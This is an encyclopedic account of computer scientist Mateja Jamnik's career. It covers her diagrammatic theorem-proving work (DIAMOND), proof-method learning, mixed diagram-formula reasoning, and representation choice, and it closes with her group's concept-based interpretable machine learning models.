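# Mateja Jamnik: academic career and research in artificial intelligence

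## Education and the Edinburgh doctorate on proofs by diagram

Mateja Jamnik is a Slovenian and British computer scientist who has been Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge since October 2019. She builds programs that model the informal, intuitive reasoning people use. The University of Cambridge's *Mateja Jamnik* describes this aim as trying to "humanise computer thinking".

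According to her curriculum vitae, Mateja Jamnik studied for a joint honours degree in mathematics and computer studies at Trent University in Canada from 1991 to 1994. She graduated with a first-class grade of 90.1% and won the President Symons Medal as the top student in her class. She then took the one-year postgraduate Diploma in Computer Science at Wolfson College, Cambridge, on a Cambridge Overseas Trust scholarship. Lawrence Paulson supervised her dissertation, which was on browsing mathematical theories as hypertext.

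Paulson created Isabelle, a theorem prover, which is a program that constructs or checks mathematical proofs step by step. Every step in these formal proofs follows a stated rule, so a machine can check them without understanding what the theorem is about. Working mathematicians seldom write proofs this way. They skip steps, argue from an example, or draw a picture and expect the reader to see the point. In an interview with Starreveld (2025), *Bringing mathematical intuition into AI models*, Jamnik traced her career to this difference. As an undergraduate, she liked intuitive proofs and wondered whether a machine could model the intuition behind them.

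In 1995 Jamnik moved to the University of Edinburgh for a doctorate. She told Starreveld that no other university in the world then had a department devoted to AI, and that the subject was going through an "AI winter", when funders had withdrawn after earlier promises came to little. She has given two accounts of how she came to work with Alan Bundy, who led Edinburgh's research on automated reasoning. In the interview she says that she applied to his group. In *Human-Like Computational Reasoning* (2021), a memoir chapter about those years, she recalls applying to the Department of Cognitive Science because she was interested in humans, not machines. Someone noticed her mathematics degree and computing diploma, and the application ended up with Bundy in the Department of Artificial Intelligence. The interview may just have shortened the story.

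Bundy's group was called DReaM and had members at three universities, Edinburgh, Heriot-Watt and Napier. Some worked on symbolic reasoning, such as how to plan a proof in outline before filling in the steps, or how to steer a proof by induction. Others tried to mechanise kinds of reasoning that people used but theorem provers mostly didn't, such as arguing by analogy or from a diagram. Jamnik joined the latter. In *Human-Like Computational Reasoning* she gives much of the credit for her choice of topic to a visitor, Alan Robinson, who showed her some "proofs without words", pictures that convince a reader of a theorem without any text. Robinson later wrote the foreword to the book based on her doctoral research.

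Bundy and Ian Green supervised the thesis. Jamnik signed it in February 1999, after taking up a research post in Birmingham, and Edinburgh awarded the degree that July.

### Penrose's challenge

Mathematicians have used diagrams since Euclid, but diagrams lost their formal standing when Frege, Russell and Hilbert rebuilt logic on axioms. Logicians generally held that a picture could illustrate or suggest a proof but could not be a proof, because pictures have no accepted syntax or semantics. In *Automating Diagrammatic Proofs of Arithmetic Arguments*, Jamnik (1999) set out to show that a diagram could be a proof and that a computer could do the reasoning.

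The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had said this was impossible. On 8 November 1995, in Jamnik's first autumn at Edinburgh, he lectured at the city's International Centre for Mathematical Sciences and argued that human mathematical reasoning contains something no computation can reproduce. His argument relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove every arithmetical truth. Penrose held that people can see by insight that the unproved statements are true, and that their thinking therefore cannot amount to running a formal system.

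Penrose's illustration was a diagrammatic proof that the first n hexagonal numbers add up to n³. The hexagonal numbers (1, 7, 19 and so on) count the dots in larger and larger hexagons. A cube with three dots along each edge has 27 dots. Removing three adjacent faces takes away a "half-shell" of 19 dots, which looks like a flat hexagon when viewed along the cube's diagonal. The next half-shell has 7 dots, and one dot remains, so 1 + 7 + 19 = 27. The audience could see that the same process would work on a cube of any size.

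Jamnik begins her reply with what Penrose did on stage, as Bundy reported it to her. Penrose proved one case, explained how to extend the procedure to other cases, and asserted that it always works. He did not write down the general procedure exactly or prove that it never fails. Jamnik, who credits most of this analysis to Bundy, points out that a program could do the same and then supply the exact procedure and the proof.

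### How to get a general proof out of particular pictures

A diagram on paper shows a particular case, such as a square of six dots by six. Drawing a square of n dots by n requires an ellipsis, which is hard to keep track of once one starts cutting up the square. A proof by diagram for all n therefore seems to need a kind of picture that doesn't exist.

Jamnik's way round this was to leave the pictures concrete and put the generality into the list of operations. She took the logic from earlier work by S. Baker on arithmetic without diagrams. It begins with a principle known as the ω-rule:

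From P(0), P(1), P(2), …, conclude that P(n) holds for every natural number n.

That is sound but useless to a computer, which would have to finish infinitely many proofs first. The constructive ω-rule adds a condition that makes it usable:

If one effective procedure, given any natural number n, returns a proof of P(n), conclude that P(n) holds for every n.

A finite program can replace the infinite list of proofs. Jamnik calls such a program a schematic proof. It is recursive, meaning that it calls itself on smaller numbers, and it produces the proof for any given n.

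An example without a diagram shows why schematic proofs might be closer to how people think. If the first item in the list a, b, c, d, e is moved to the back, and this is done five times, the original list returns. Most people see at once that a list of any length returns after as many moves as it has items. A conventional theorem prover has trouble proving this by induction on the length of the list, because after one move the list no longer matches the case already proved. The program then has to find a more general theorem about two lists joined end to end, which the schematic proof does not need. Jamnik acknowledges that she had only anecdotal evidence for the psychological claim, and she reports that the computer scientist David McAllester claimed to see the general principle immediately, without working through a case.

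### What DIAMOND does

The program that carries this out is DIAMOND, short for Diagrammatic Reasoning and Deduction. Its diagrams consist of dots, grouped into squares, rectangles, triangles, rows, columns and L-shapes (which Jamnik calls "ells"). The standard example is the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n²:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

The user starts by proving particular cases. For n = 6, the user represents n² as a square of 36 dots and cuts off two adjacent sides, an L-shape of 11 dots (two sides of six, minus the shared corner). This leaves a square of 25 dots. Further cuts of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 dots use up the square, so 36 = 11 + 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1. Cutting preserves the total number of dots, so a sequence of cuts can prove that two numbers are equal. DIAMOND records the sequence, and the user repeats the process for another value of n.

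With two such records the program looks for the pattern. It compares the longer with the shorter and treats the difference as a candidate for the repeated step. Here the record for n = 6 has one more cut than the record for n = 5, so the schematic proof comes out as:

proof(n + 1) = [cut one L-shape], proof(n)

proof(0) = [ ]

The proof for a square of side n + 1 is to cut off one L-shape and then follow the proof for a square of side n. For a square of side 0, there is nothing to do.

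The task is harder when the number of operations in a step changes with n. In *On Automating Diagrammatic Proofs of Arithmetic Arguments*, Jamnik, Bundy and Green (1999) give a fuller version of the same proof, in which the user also shows that each L-shape holds an odd number of dots by removing pairs from its two ends until only the corner is left. An L-shape of side 4 needs three removals and one of side 3 needs two. DIAMOND assumes that the count has the form an + b, so it solves 4a + b = 3 and 3a + b = 2, and gets n − 1. However, the program cannot determine in advance where one round of the proof ends and the next begins, so the second count is uncertain. It tries every possible value and rejects those that fail. For instance, a value of one removal at n = 3 gives the formula 2n − 5, which would require minus one removals at n = 2.

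A user may also choose examples that are further apart. If the two cases are n and n + 2, they differ by two cuts, and DIAMOND checks whether this difference breaks down into two identical smaller steps. If a theorem needs separate proofs for even and odd numbers, and the user has supplied one example of each, the program prompts the user for more examples.

At this stage the schematic proof is only an educated guess, and such guesses have misled mathematicians before. Jamnik cites Cauchy's proof of Euler's theorem that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. Cauchy removed a face, flattened the rest and trimmed it triangle by triangle. This method works on a cube and other simple solids, and people believed it worked in general until someone produced polyhedra on which it fails. DIAMOND therefore verifies the schematic proof by passing it to Clam, a proof-planning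 program from Bundy's group, along with a symbolic description of what each cut does to each shape. Clam then searches for a proof by induction.

For the odd numbers the induction is short. When n = 0 there is no square and there are no L-shapes, so the two sides agree. Now suppose that proof(n) turns a square of side n into L-shapes of sides 1 to n. Given a square of side n + 1, proof(n + 1) first cuts off the L-shape of side n + 1. What remains is a square of side n, and proof(n) deals with that by assumption. Counting dots takes the result back to arithmetic, because a square of side n has n² of them and an L-shape of side i has 2i − 1:

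n² = Σ (2i − 1), with i running from 1 to n

Jamnik and colleagues print this sum with i starting from 0. In ordinary arithmetic, this adds a term of −1, so the total for n = 6 would be 35 instead of 36. This does not affect the cutting, because their theory defines an L-shape of side 0 as an empty diagram.

### Results and limits

Jamnik and colleagues report using three theorems to develop DIAMOND and 26 more to test it. The thesis gives thirteen of the proofs in full and omits about fifteen others as too simple or too similar. Some of the thirteen are recursive, like the one above, while others take the same number of steps for every n. One of the latter shows that every odd square is eight times a triangular number, plus one. A square of 49 dots, for example, can be split into the middle dot and four surrounding rectangles of 12, each of which can be cut diagonally into two triangles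 of 6.

DIAMOND found schematic proofs for all thirteen, but Clam could verify only eleven. The other two involve subtracting one from n, which Clam handled badly, and Jamnik confirmed them by hand.

It is hard to say how impressive these totals are. Jamnik concedes that the theorems available for testing were the sort the system was designed to prove, and there was no rival program to compare it with. I think testing the system on theorems that someone else had collected would give a more informative figure.

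Jamnik went through Roger Nelsen's collection *Proofs Without Words*, which has 44 theorems about natural numbers. Seven rely on areas rather than dots and fall outside DIAMOND's scope. Of the remaining 37, DIAMOND could prove seven. Twelve needed shapes or cuts the program lacked, another twelve needed three dimensions, and six involved more than one variable. Jamnik thought most of these obstacles could be removed. Some plainly could, since adding a new shape is routine work, but handling several variables would have meant redesigning the part of the program that generalises.

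That part had other restrictions too. The number of times an operation occurred had to be linear in n, so DIAMOND would miss any proof in which the count grew as n² or 2ⁿ, although Jamnik had not come across a theorem that needed one. The user also had to make the cuts in a set order, so someone who cut off all the L-shapes first and then took them apart would get no general proof. The recursion had to be of the simplest kind, with each proof calling the previous one once. DIAMOND could not extract a proof that cuts a square into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on, because that proof has to call itself four times.

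Jamnik never found a case in which DIAMOND extracted a plausible schematic proof that the verification step then showed to be wrong. Cauchy's recipe would have been the obvious test, but DIAMOND could not handle polyhedra. The tests therefore show that the verification step accepts correct proofs, but provide little evidence of how it handles incorrect ones. If Clam had failed to verify a schematic proof, this would have meant only that Clam found no proof, so it would not have settled whether the schematic proof was wrong.

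The computer scientist Bob Boyer also raised an objection of principle with Bundy, that schematic proofs only postpone induction until the verification. This seems right, because the diagrams prove each particular case, but proving the theorem for all n takes a symbolic induction much like the one in a textbook. Jamnik compared the two and found them similar in structure, though the diagrammatic route usually needed fewer auxiliary results because facts such as a + b = b + a are built into the way dots behave. DIAMOND therefore shows that steps performed on diagrams can be part of a formal proof, but not that diagrams can prove a general theorem without symbolic reasoning.

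DIAMOND could not prove the theorem from Penrose's lecture because it had no cubes and could only display two dimensions. Another researcher, Farrow, had built a three-dimensional viewer that let a user peel the cube and record the steps, but nobody had connected it to DIAMOND when Jamnik finished. She worked out on paper what the program would extract from such a record (remove a half-shell, flatten it, continue with the smaller cube) and saw no obstacle to building it. Her expectation is reasonable, since the pattern closely resembles the one for odd numbers, but she did not demonstrate it.

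The Gödel argument also survives. Arithmetic with the constructive ω-rule in place of induction is complete, but its schematic proofs must be verified in an ordinary formal system, which is still incomplete by Gödel's theorem. Jamnik acknowledges that this appears to support Penrose. She replies that people normally leave out the verification, as Penrose did in his lecture, so it is odd to require it of a machine.

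I think the answer to Penrose is therefore partial.

 

DIAMOND mechanises the step from a few examples to a general rule and the check that the rule holds, both of which Penrose had presented as matters of insight. The user still supplies the main idea, as Jamnik told Starreveld. For example, the user has to see that a square is worth cutting into L-shapes. Jamnik and colleagues call DIAMOND an "interactive proof checker", with a program that discovers diagrammatic proofs as a long-term goal. In her thesis, she sketched how such a program could start by trying every available cut on small diagrams, with rules of thumb to narrow the search. More than twenty years later, in *Human-Like Computational Reasoning*, she still listed the discovery of such proofs as part of her group's ongoing work.

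## Research posts at Birmingham and Cambridge, 1998–2019

Jamnik moved from Edinburgh to the University of Birmingham in December 1998 and worked as a Research Fellow in its School of Computer Science until February 2002. She spent March 2002 as a visiting researcher at the University of Saarland in Saarbrücken, then returned to Cambridge, where she has worked ever since. From April 2002 to April 2012 she held an Advanced Research Fellowship there from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. Cambridge also made her a lecturer in January 2003, and she held both positions until the fellowship ended.

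She was promoted to Senior Lecturer and then to Reader, the grade below professor. She has held the readership since 2017, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Officers in Institutions Placed under the Supervision of the General Board* (2019). She became a professor on 1 October 2019. Her promotion was part of a university round in which the General Board had recommended 43 professorships, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Senior Academic Promotions, 1 October 2019 exercise* (2019).

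Jamnik lists the fellowship's title as "Automating Informal Human Mathematical Reasoning" and its value as £203,398, or about £20,000 a year for ten years. Her short 2003 statement in *Informal Human Mathematical Reasoning* describes the plan behind it. She wanted programs to reason with diagrams and learn general techniques from solved examples, and eventually to learn techniques that combine geometric operations with symbolic steps.

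Her book *Mathematical Reasoning with Diagrams* (2001), which grew out of her doctorate, appeared while she was at Birmingham. The first international conference on the Theory and Application of Diagrams took place in 2000, and Jamnik lists herself as a co-founder of the series. According to the University of Cambridge, she sat on the programme committee of every meeting from 2000 to 2018 and joined the steering committee in 2004. She was local chair in 2004, conference chair in 2010 and programme chair in 2016. Peter Cheng, one of the three editors of the first proceedings, later worked with her on how to choose between diagrams and other ways of representing a problem.

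### LearnOmatic: learning proof methods from examples

Jamnik's first project after her doctorate concerned learning. Bundy's group in Edinburgh had developed proof planning, in which a program assembles a proof from proof methods instead of single logical rules. A proof method is a reusable pattern of steps that the program can apply as one step. It has preconditions that determine when it applies, a small program that transforms the current goal, and postconditions that describe the result. Good methods leave the planner with fewer choices to search through, but someone with expert knowledge has to write them.

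In *Towards Learning New Methods in Proof Planning* (2000), Jamnik, Manfred Kerber and Christoph Benzmüller proposed that a planner could learn its methods from worked proofs. By 2002, Jamnik, Kerber and Martin Pollet had a working system, LearnOmatic, which added a learning program to Omega, an existing proof planner.

The input is a small number of proofs that follow a similar pattern. One set of examples comes from group theory, where e is the identity (combining it with anything changes nothing) and a⁻¹ is the inverse that cancels a. Omega simplifies an expression in four steps:

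a ∘ ((a⁻¹ ∘ c) ∘ b)

= (a ∘ (a⁻¹ ∘ c)) ∘ b, by moving the brackets to the left

= ((a ∘ a⁻¹) ∘ c) ∘ b, by moving them again

= (e ∘ c) ∘ b, by cancelling a against its inverse

= c ∘ b, by dropping the identity

LearnOmatic discards the formulas and keeps only the names of the steps: move, move, cancel, drop. A second example has one move before the cancellation, and it needs a different cancellation rule because the inverse is to the left of a. A third example has three moves before the cancellation. From these three lists, the program learns a new method that moves the brackets any number of times, cancels by either rule, and then drops the identity.

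To find such a pattern, the program cuts each list into pieces of every possible length and compresses repeated pieces into one piece with a count. It then looks for pieces that the lists share. If the counts differ between examples, it generalises them to "any number of times"; otherwise it keeps the number. Where nothing matches, it joins the alternatives with an "or". Several patterns may fit, so it prefers the one with the fewest primitive steps, and then the more specific one. For example, it would choose "a pair of a's, any number of times" over "a, any number of times", because the first allows only even numbers of a's and is less likely to overgeneralise.

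The drawback of this simplification is that a bare list of steps has no preconditions, so Omega can test whether a learnt method applies only by trying to run it, searching through the possible repetitions and alternatives until some sequence works.

Jamnik, Kerber and colleagues (2002), in *Automatic Learning of Proof Methods in Proof Planning*, tested the system on 11 theorems of group theory, 881 theorems about residue classes (arithmetic modulo a fixed number) and 120 statements of set theory, some of them false. They ran Omega with and without the learnt methods and counted its attempts to match a method to the current goal, the most expensive part of the search. These are some of the averages:

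| Type of statement | Match attempts, standard | Match attempts, with learnt methods | Proof steps, standard | Proof steps, with learnt methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory, simple | 94.2 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Group theory, complex | no proof found | 189.6 | no proof found | 9.8 |
| Modulo 9, check every case | 4,769.1 | 1,132.2 | 453.1 | 2.0 |
| Modulo 9, find one case that works | 1,996.1 | 1,640.5 | 111.2 | 78.4 |
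| Set theory, three variables | 45.6 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| Set theory, one variable | 26.9 | 42.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The shorter proofs save less work than their length suggests. To show that multiplication modulo 6 is associative, Omega has to check all 216 combinations of three numbers. Jamnik, Kerber and Pollet report in *Automatic Learning in Proof Planning* that its plan shrank from 441 steps to 2, but the learnt method still checks all 216 cases. The fall in match attempts is better evidence of the saving, because the count includes the attempts Omega makes while testing a learnt method. For the associativity theorem, it dropped from 4,431 to 680.

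The complex group theorems are the strongest result. Without the learnt methods, Omega found no proof of them in four hours of processor time, because it had no guidance on when to move brackets left or right. However, the whole group theory test contained only eleven theorems.

Running times were mixed. The conference paper reports a saving of up to 50% for residue classes, but the fuller technical report shows that this held only for theorems where only the method of checking every case applied. Omega took 80% longer than before where only the search for a single working case applied, and 25% longer where both methods applied. Simple group theorems took about twice as long. Jamnik and colleagues attribute the delays mainly to their implementation, which copied the current proof each time it tested a learnt method. That seems plausible where match attempts fell but time rose. It would not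 account for the results on set theory statements in one variable, where match attempts increased.

Those statements also show how much depended on the choice of examples. All the set theory proofs used for learning had three variables, so the program learnt to remove exactly three "for all" signs. This method was useless for a statement with one variable, and Omega wasted time trying it. The researchers acknowledge that examples with one, three and five variables would have produced a more general method. The program also could not learn a rule such as "do the last step exactly as often as the first", and in the worst case its running time grew exponentially with the length of the examples.

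### Diabelli and MixR: diagrams and formulas in one proof

DIAMOND could only prove theorems that fit entirely into diagrams. Many proofs need a formula for one part and a picture for another. Jamnik's 2003 statement gives an example, the theorem that the average of two non-negative numbers is at least the square root of their product:

(a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab)

Squaring both sides and multiplying by 4 turns this into a² + 2ab + b² ≥ 4ab, which a diagram can prove. The left-hand side is the area of a square with sides of a + b, and four a-by-b rectangles fit inside it without overlapping. If a and b differ, the rectangles leave a square gap in the middle.

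In 2008 Jamnik described the fellowship's work on such mixed proofs for a general audience in the University of Cambridge's *Humans often use diagrams for reasoning, but can computers do the same?* Her example was a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners missing. Dominoes cannot cover it, because each domino covers one white and one black square and the missing corners have the same colour. People grasp this easily, but she wrote that no existing system could solve the problem so intuitively. She planned to combine DIAMOND with an established theorem prover.

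In 2012 she and Matej Urbas published Diabelli, a system that combines Paulson's symbolic theorem prover Isabelle with Speedith, a newer program for reasoning with spider diagrams. In these diagrams, closed curves represent sets, and a "spider", a chain of linked dots, represents something that lies in one of several regions. Diabelli accepts statements in diagrams, formulas or both, and lets the user combine steps from the two programs in a single proof.

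MixR, which Urbas and Jamnik presented in 2014, is the general framework behind this. To connect another reasoning program, a developer writes a "driver" for it, and MixR handles the communication between programs. MixR's main device is a placeholder, which lets a formula contain foreign material such as a drawing or photograph. The theorem prover treats the placeholder as opaque. When the proof requires a fact about the material, MixR calls an outside tool that can read it.

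PicProc, another system built with MixR, applied this to a statement about a shape in a bitmap image. An image-processing tool measured the shape's area and passed the number to the symbolic prover, which did the arithmetic. The image tool then completed the proof by establishing that the shape was a square.

Placeholders avoid the need to translate everything into one language, which is especially useful where no translation exists. But they weaken the guarantee that a formal proof normally provides. The prover can check the arithmetic, but it relies on the image tool for the area and the shape, and a mistake there would carry through to the conclusion. MixR also does not determine which representation to use at each point.

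### iCon: explaining errors in ontologies

From 2016 to 2019 the Leverhulme Trust funded a project called Accessible Reasoning with Diagrams. According to Jamnik, the grant was £367,728. The project was about ontologies, which are formal catalogues of a field's concepts and their properties and relations. Experts in a field often cannot read an ontology's logical notation, so they struggle to find its errors.

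Existing software could detect that an ontology contradicted itself and pick out a smallest set of statements responsible. It did not show how those statements led to the contradiction, and experiments had found that people struggled to work this out. Some theorem provers produced an explanation, but in the same logical symbols as the statements.

Jamnik, Zohreh Shams, Gem Stapleton and Yuri Sato published iCon in 2018 to give such explanations in pictures. It uses concept diagrams, which extend spider diagrams with arrows for relations. One example has separate curves for Person and Animal, with a dot for Helen inside Person. Rex is drawn as a spider with one foot in Cat and one in Dog because he could be either. A dashed arrow from Helen to Rex means that she owns him as a pet and may own others, while a solid arrow would mean that he is her only pet.

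If someone added the statement that Rex is a person, Rex would have to lie inside two curves that do not overlap, so the contradiction would be visible in the diagram. Errors in real ontologies usually take more steps to expose. The user gives iCon the responsible statements and the conclusion that follows from them, all as diagrams, then applies rules that redraw the diagrams until they match the conclusion. The resulting sequence of diagrams shows how the statements interact, and so where a repair might go.

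iCon took its rules from a standard set for OWL 2 RL, a restricted version of the main ontology language, and redrew them as operations on diagrams. Concept diagrams themselves can express almost everything in the full language, OWL 2, so the notation reaches further than these rules do. The user also had to build the proof interactively. The case for iCon relies on studies in which people found concept diagrams more accessible than competing notations. That is good evidence for the notation, but a more direct test would be whether people repair faulty ontologies faster or more accurately with iCon's proofs in front of them.

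### Choosing how to put a problem

Each of these diagram systems assumed that somebody had already chosen the representation, the form in which the problem is expressed. *Human-Like Computational Reasoning* describes how to choose the right representation for a given problem and user as a fundamental question that the earlier work had left unanswered. Jamnik began working on this question in 2018 with Cheng, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, and with Daniel Raggi, Aaron Stockdill and others. EPSRC provided £302,963 for 2018–2019 and £1,158,000 for 2020–2023.

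The memoir chapter illustrates the question with a probability problem. A quarter of all animals are birds. Two thirds of all birds can fly, and half of all flying animals are birds. Birds have feathers. What is the probability that an animal is neither a bird nor able to fly?

One way to solve it is with areas. Draw a rectangle for all animals and mark off a quarter of it for the birds. Two thirds of that quarter, or 1/6 of the whole rectangle, are birds that fly. Half of all flying animals are birds, so the flying animals that are not birds must take up an equal area, another 1/6, in the other three quarters. What remains there is the answer:

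3/4 − 1/6 = 7/12

The same problem also fits into a table. With twelve animals, every entry is a whole number:

| | Can fly | Cannot fly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Other animals | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Three of the twelve animals are birds, and two of those fly. These two are half of the flying animals, so two of the nine other animals also fly. The remaining seven are neither birds nor able to fly, which again gives 7/12.

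A mathematician might prefer the notation of conditional probability, in which Pr(fly | bird) = 2/3 means that two thirds of birds fly. This notation is compact and can be solved by standard rules, but the reader has to know them. Jamnik suggests that the rectangle is probably best for schoolchildren and the formulas for more advanced mathematicians. The table falls between the two because it needs no special notation, but the reader has to keep track of rows, columns and totals.

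To automate such a choice, the researchers describe the problem and the available representations by their properties. Formal properties concern content, such as quantities and operations, and the description marks how important each one is to the problem. The program looks for correspondences between the two descriptions. In the bird problem, "probability" corresponds to Pr and "given" to the vertical bar in Pr(fly | bird). A representation ranks higher if it can express more of the important properties. The remark about feathers should count for little because the solution does not use it.

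The researchers then use nine cognitive properties to estimate how much effort a representation demands, from recognising single symbols to working through the whole solution. They first calculate this effort for a typical user, then adjust it using a few short tests of the individual's abilities. The resulting ranking of representations can therefore differ between two people with the same problem.

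The prototypes showed that a program can carry out this analysis. But as of 2021 the developer still had to assign the values in the formal descriptions by hand, so the system relied on some of the human expertise it was supposed to automate. A ranking is also useful only if people do better with the top-ranked representation, and testing that would require comparing how users perform with different recommendations. In *Endowing machines with the expert human ability to select representations*, Jamnik and Cheng wrote that the longer-term aim was to build AI systems that choose representations to suit each user's preferences and abilities. Personalised mathematics tutoring was one of the intended applications.

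The later publications extend the work from choosing representations to transforming and generating them. Jamnik's list of publications includes a 2022 study of the representations that experts recommend and a 2024 paper on generating visual representations of mathematical knowledge. Another 2024 paper presents Oruga, a program that implements the group's "representational systems theory", a general account of how to encode, analyse and transform representations. A book on the theory by Raggi, Stapleton, Jamnik and colleagues was still forthcoming in July 2025.

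## The Cambridge research group: interpretable models, mathematics and medicine

As a professor, Jamnik has worked mostly on machine learning, and representation choice has become one of several topics in her research. By 2024, 11 of her doctoral students had graduated and she was supervising 12 more, three of whom were about to submit their theses. Nine postdoctoral researchers had worked for her, and she counted 51 papers since 2021.

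Jamnik puts her grants at about £16.2 million, but this total appears to include the full value of awards she shares with others. She is a co-investigator on the two largest. One is £7,827,198 for a doctoral training centre in AI for decision-making, run jointly by Manchester and Cambridge, which should train 70 PhD students. The other is US$6.5 million from the US Department of Defense for breast cancer research. The remaining six awards on her curriculum vitae total about £2.9 million, which is a better guide to the funding for work she has led or supervised herself.

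Jamnik's most frequent co-authors are Pietro Liò and Nikola Simidjievski on biological and medical data, Adrian Weller on interpretable models and Wenda Li on mathematics. Zohreh Shams worked on iCon and then on concept-based models, and by 2025 she also had a post at the company Leap Laboratories. Of the former students, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga had moved to Oxford by February 2026, and Albert Jiang went to the French AI company Mistral.

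Jamnik also says that three of her students founded a start-up based on new methods of explaining AI, but doesn't name it. The description fits Tenyks, founded by Botty Dimanov, Dmitry Kazhdan and Maleakhi Wijaya, who wrote a 2021 paper with her on using concepts to explain why a model's data have changed.

### Concept-based models

An ordinary neural network turns an image into an answer through a long series of numbers that mean nothing to a person. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues split this process in two. One function, g, turns the input x into a list of concepts that people understand, and another, f, computes the answer from the concepts:

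answer = f(g(x))

For a knee X-ray, one concept might be "bone spurs" and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. A radiologist can see which concepts the model found and, if it missed a bone spur, correct that concept and have the model recompute its answer. Researchers call this a concept intervention.

However, somebody has to choose the concepts and label them in the training images. If the labels leave out something that matters, f cannot properly take it into account, and accuracy falls.

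Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept more room. (Espinosa Zarlenga and Pietro Barbiero share first authorship.) Their model computes two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each concept in an image. One, c⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, c⁻, represents it as absent. The model also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and mixes the vectors accordingly:

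c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

It then puts the mixtures for all the concepts side by side and computes the answer from them, usually with a simple linear formula.

Suppose the concept is "has white wings" and the model estimates p = 0.2 for a bird whose wings are plainly white. The mixture is 0.2·c⁺ + 0.8·c⁻, so the "absent" vector gets most of the weight. A birdwatcher who changes p to 1 replaces the mixture with c⁺ alone.

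This correction can change the answer. In a made-up example where c⁺ = (3, 1) and c⁻ = (−1, 2), it changes the mixture from (−0.2, 1.8) to (3, 1). If the score for a white-winged species is twice the first number minus the second, it rises from −2.2 to 5. The vectors for real photographs had 16 numbers each. During training, the researchers also corrected each concept with a 25% probability, which made later corrections more effective.

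One of their tests used concepts that did not fully determine the answer. They sorted photographs of celebrities into 256 classes, one for each combination of eight yes-or-no attributes, but labelled only six of the attributes as concepts, so a model that got all six right would still have four classes to choose from. The concept embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network with no concepts. A rival design, which added unlabelled numbers to the concepts, could also be accurate, but correcting its concepts had little effect.

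Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, later repeated the comparison on more tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers, before any corrections. The last column is for MixCEM, a newer version that they introduced in the same paper:

| Task | No concepts | Concept bottleneck | Concept embedding | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all concepts | 71.2 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
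| Birds, 25% of concepts | 71.4 | 56.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Animals, all concepts | 89.2 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Animals, 10% of concepts | 89.3 | 76.3 | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| Celebrity faces | 25.4 | 24.2 | 34.9 | 35.6 |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 80.8 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 78.6 |

The concept embedding model's advantage is clearest when concepts are missing. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, it loses about two points, while the original design loses more than 14.

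### Information that leaks past the concepts

The extra accuracy must come from information beyond the labels. The model computes new c⁺ and c⁻ vectors for every image, so the vectors for "has white wings" can also carry information about the beak or the background. This helps the model find the right answer but makes the explanation less complete than it looks.

Jamnik's group had already found such leakage in the original design. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Andrei Margeloiu, Matthew Ashman, Umang Bhatt and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten medical concepts. They gave each model only one concept and compared it with a predictor given that concept's true value.

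A predictor given only the true value of the tenth concept graded the arthritis with an error of 0.80. A concept bottleneck model using only that concept had an error of 0.44 when the researchers trained its two parts together, nearly as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. One concept does not contain that much information about the grade, so the model must have encoded other information about the X-ray in the number meant to represent the concept. Training the two parts independently largely prevented this and gave an error of 0.79.

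Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept. Even in independently trained models, "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg color" did not depend on the leg. They warn that the mapping methods may not suit these models, so this evidence is weaker than that from the X-ray test.

Researchers outside the group have since made the same criticism. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that a component can predict a concept and still encode other information. To prevent this, they penalise the model during training for keeping anything irrelevant to the concept. Jamnik's group has instead mostly allowed this leakage for the sake of accuracy, while trying to control it.

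The 2025 paper showed why it needs controlling. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random specks to test images and then corrected every concept. The concept embedding model was still much less accurate on these images than on clean ones. Changing p to 1 selects c⁺, but the model computed c⁺ from the speckled image, so c⁺ is still affected by the specks. The researchers call this "leakage poisoning". The original bottleneck models avoid it because a correction sets the concept to 1 regardless of the image.

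This is a serious weakness because an expert's help would be most useful when an image is unclear. The researchers give the example of a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read.

MixCEM splits each vector into a fixed part u, which is the same for every image, and a part r that depends on the image. For the "present" vector:

c⁺ = u⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺

Here H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and 1 when p = 0.5. About 92% of the image-specific part is kept at p = 0.99, but only 28% at p = 0.2. Damaged images tend to make predictions less certain, so the model relies more on the fixed part. The "absent" vector works the same way.

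With corrections, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than the concept embedding model on speckled images. Without them, corrupting 5% of the pixels still cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% on the bird task with a quarter of the concepts, while the older model fell to 24.1%. Experts also cannot correct a concept they cannot make out themselves. The method depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images, so a confident mistake could still let harmful information through.

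The group's latest work, led by Oscar Hill, uses the extra information in the vectors to look for finer concepts (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*). A model trained only on the label "contains vegetables" may still represent onions and carrots differently. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector down into a few active features, and treat each feature as a possible sub-concept. A new model then learns the sub-concepts along with the original concepts, and a person can correct either.

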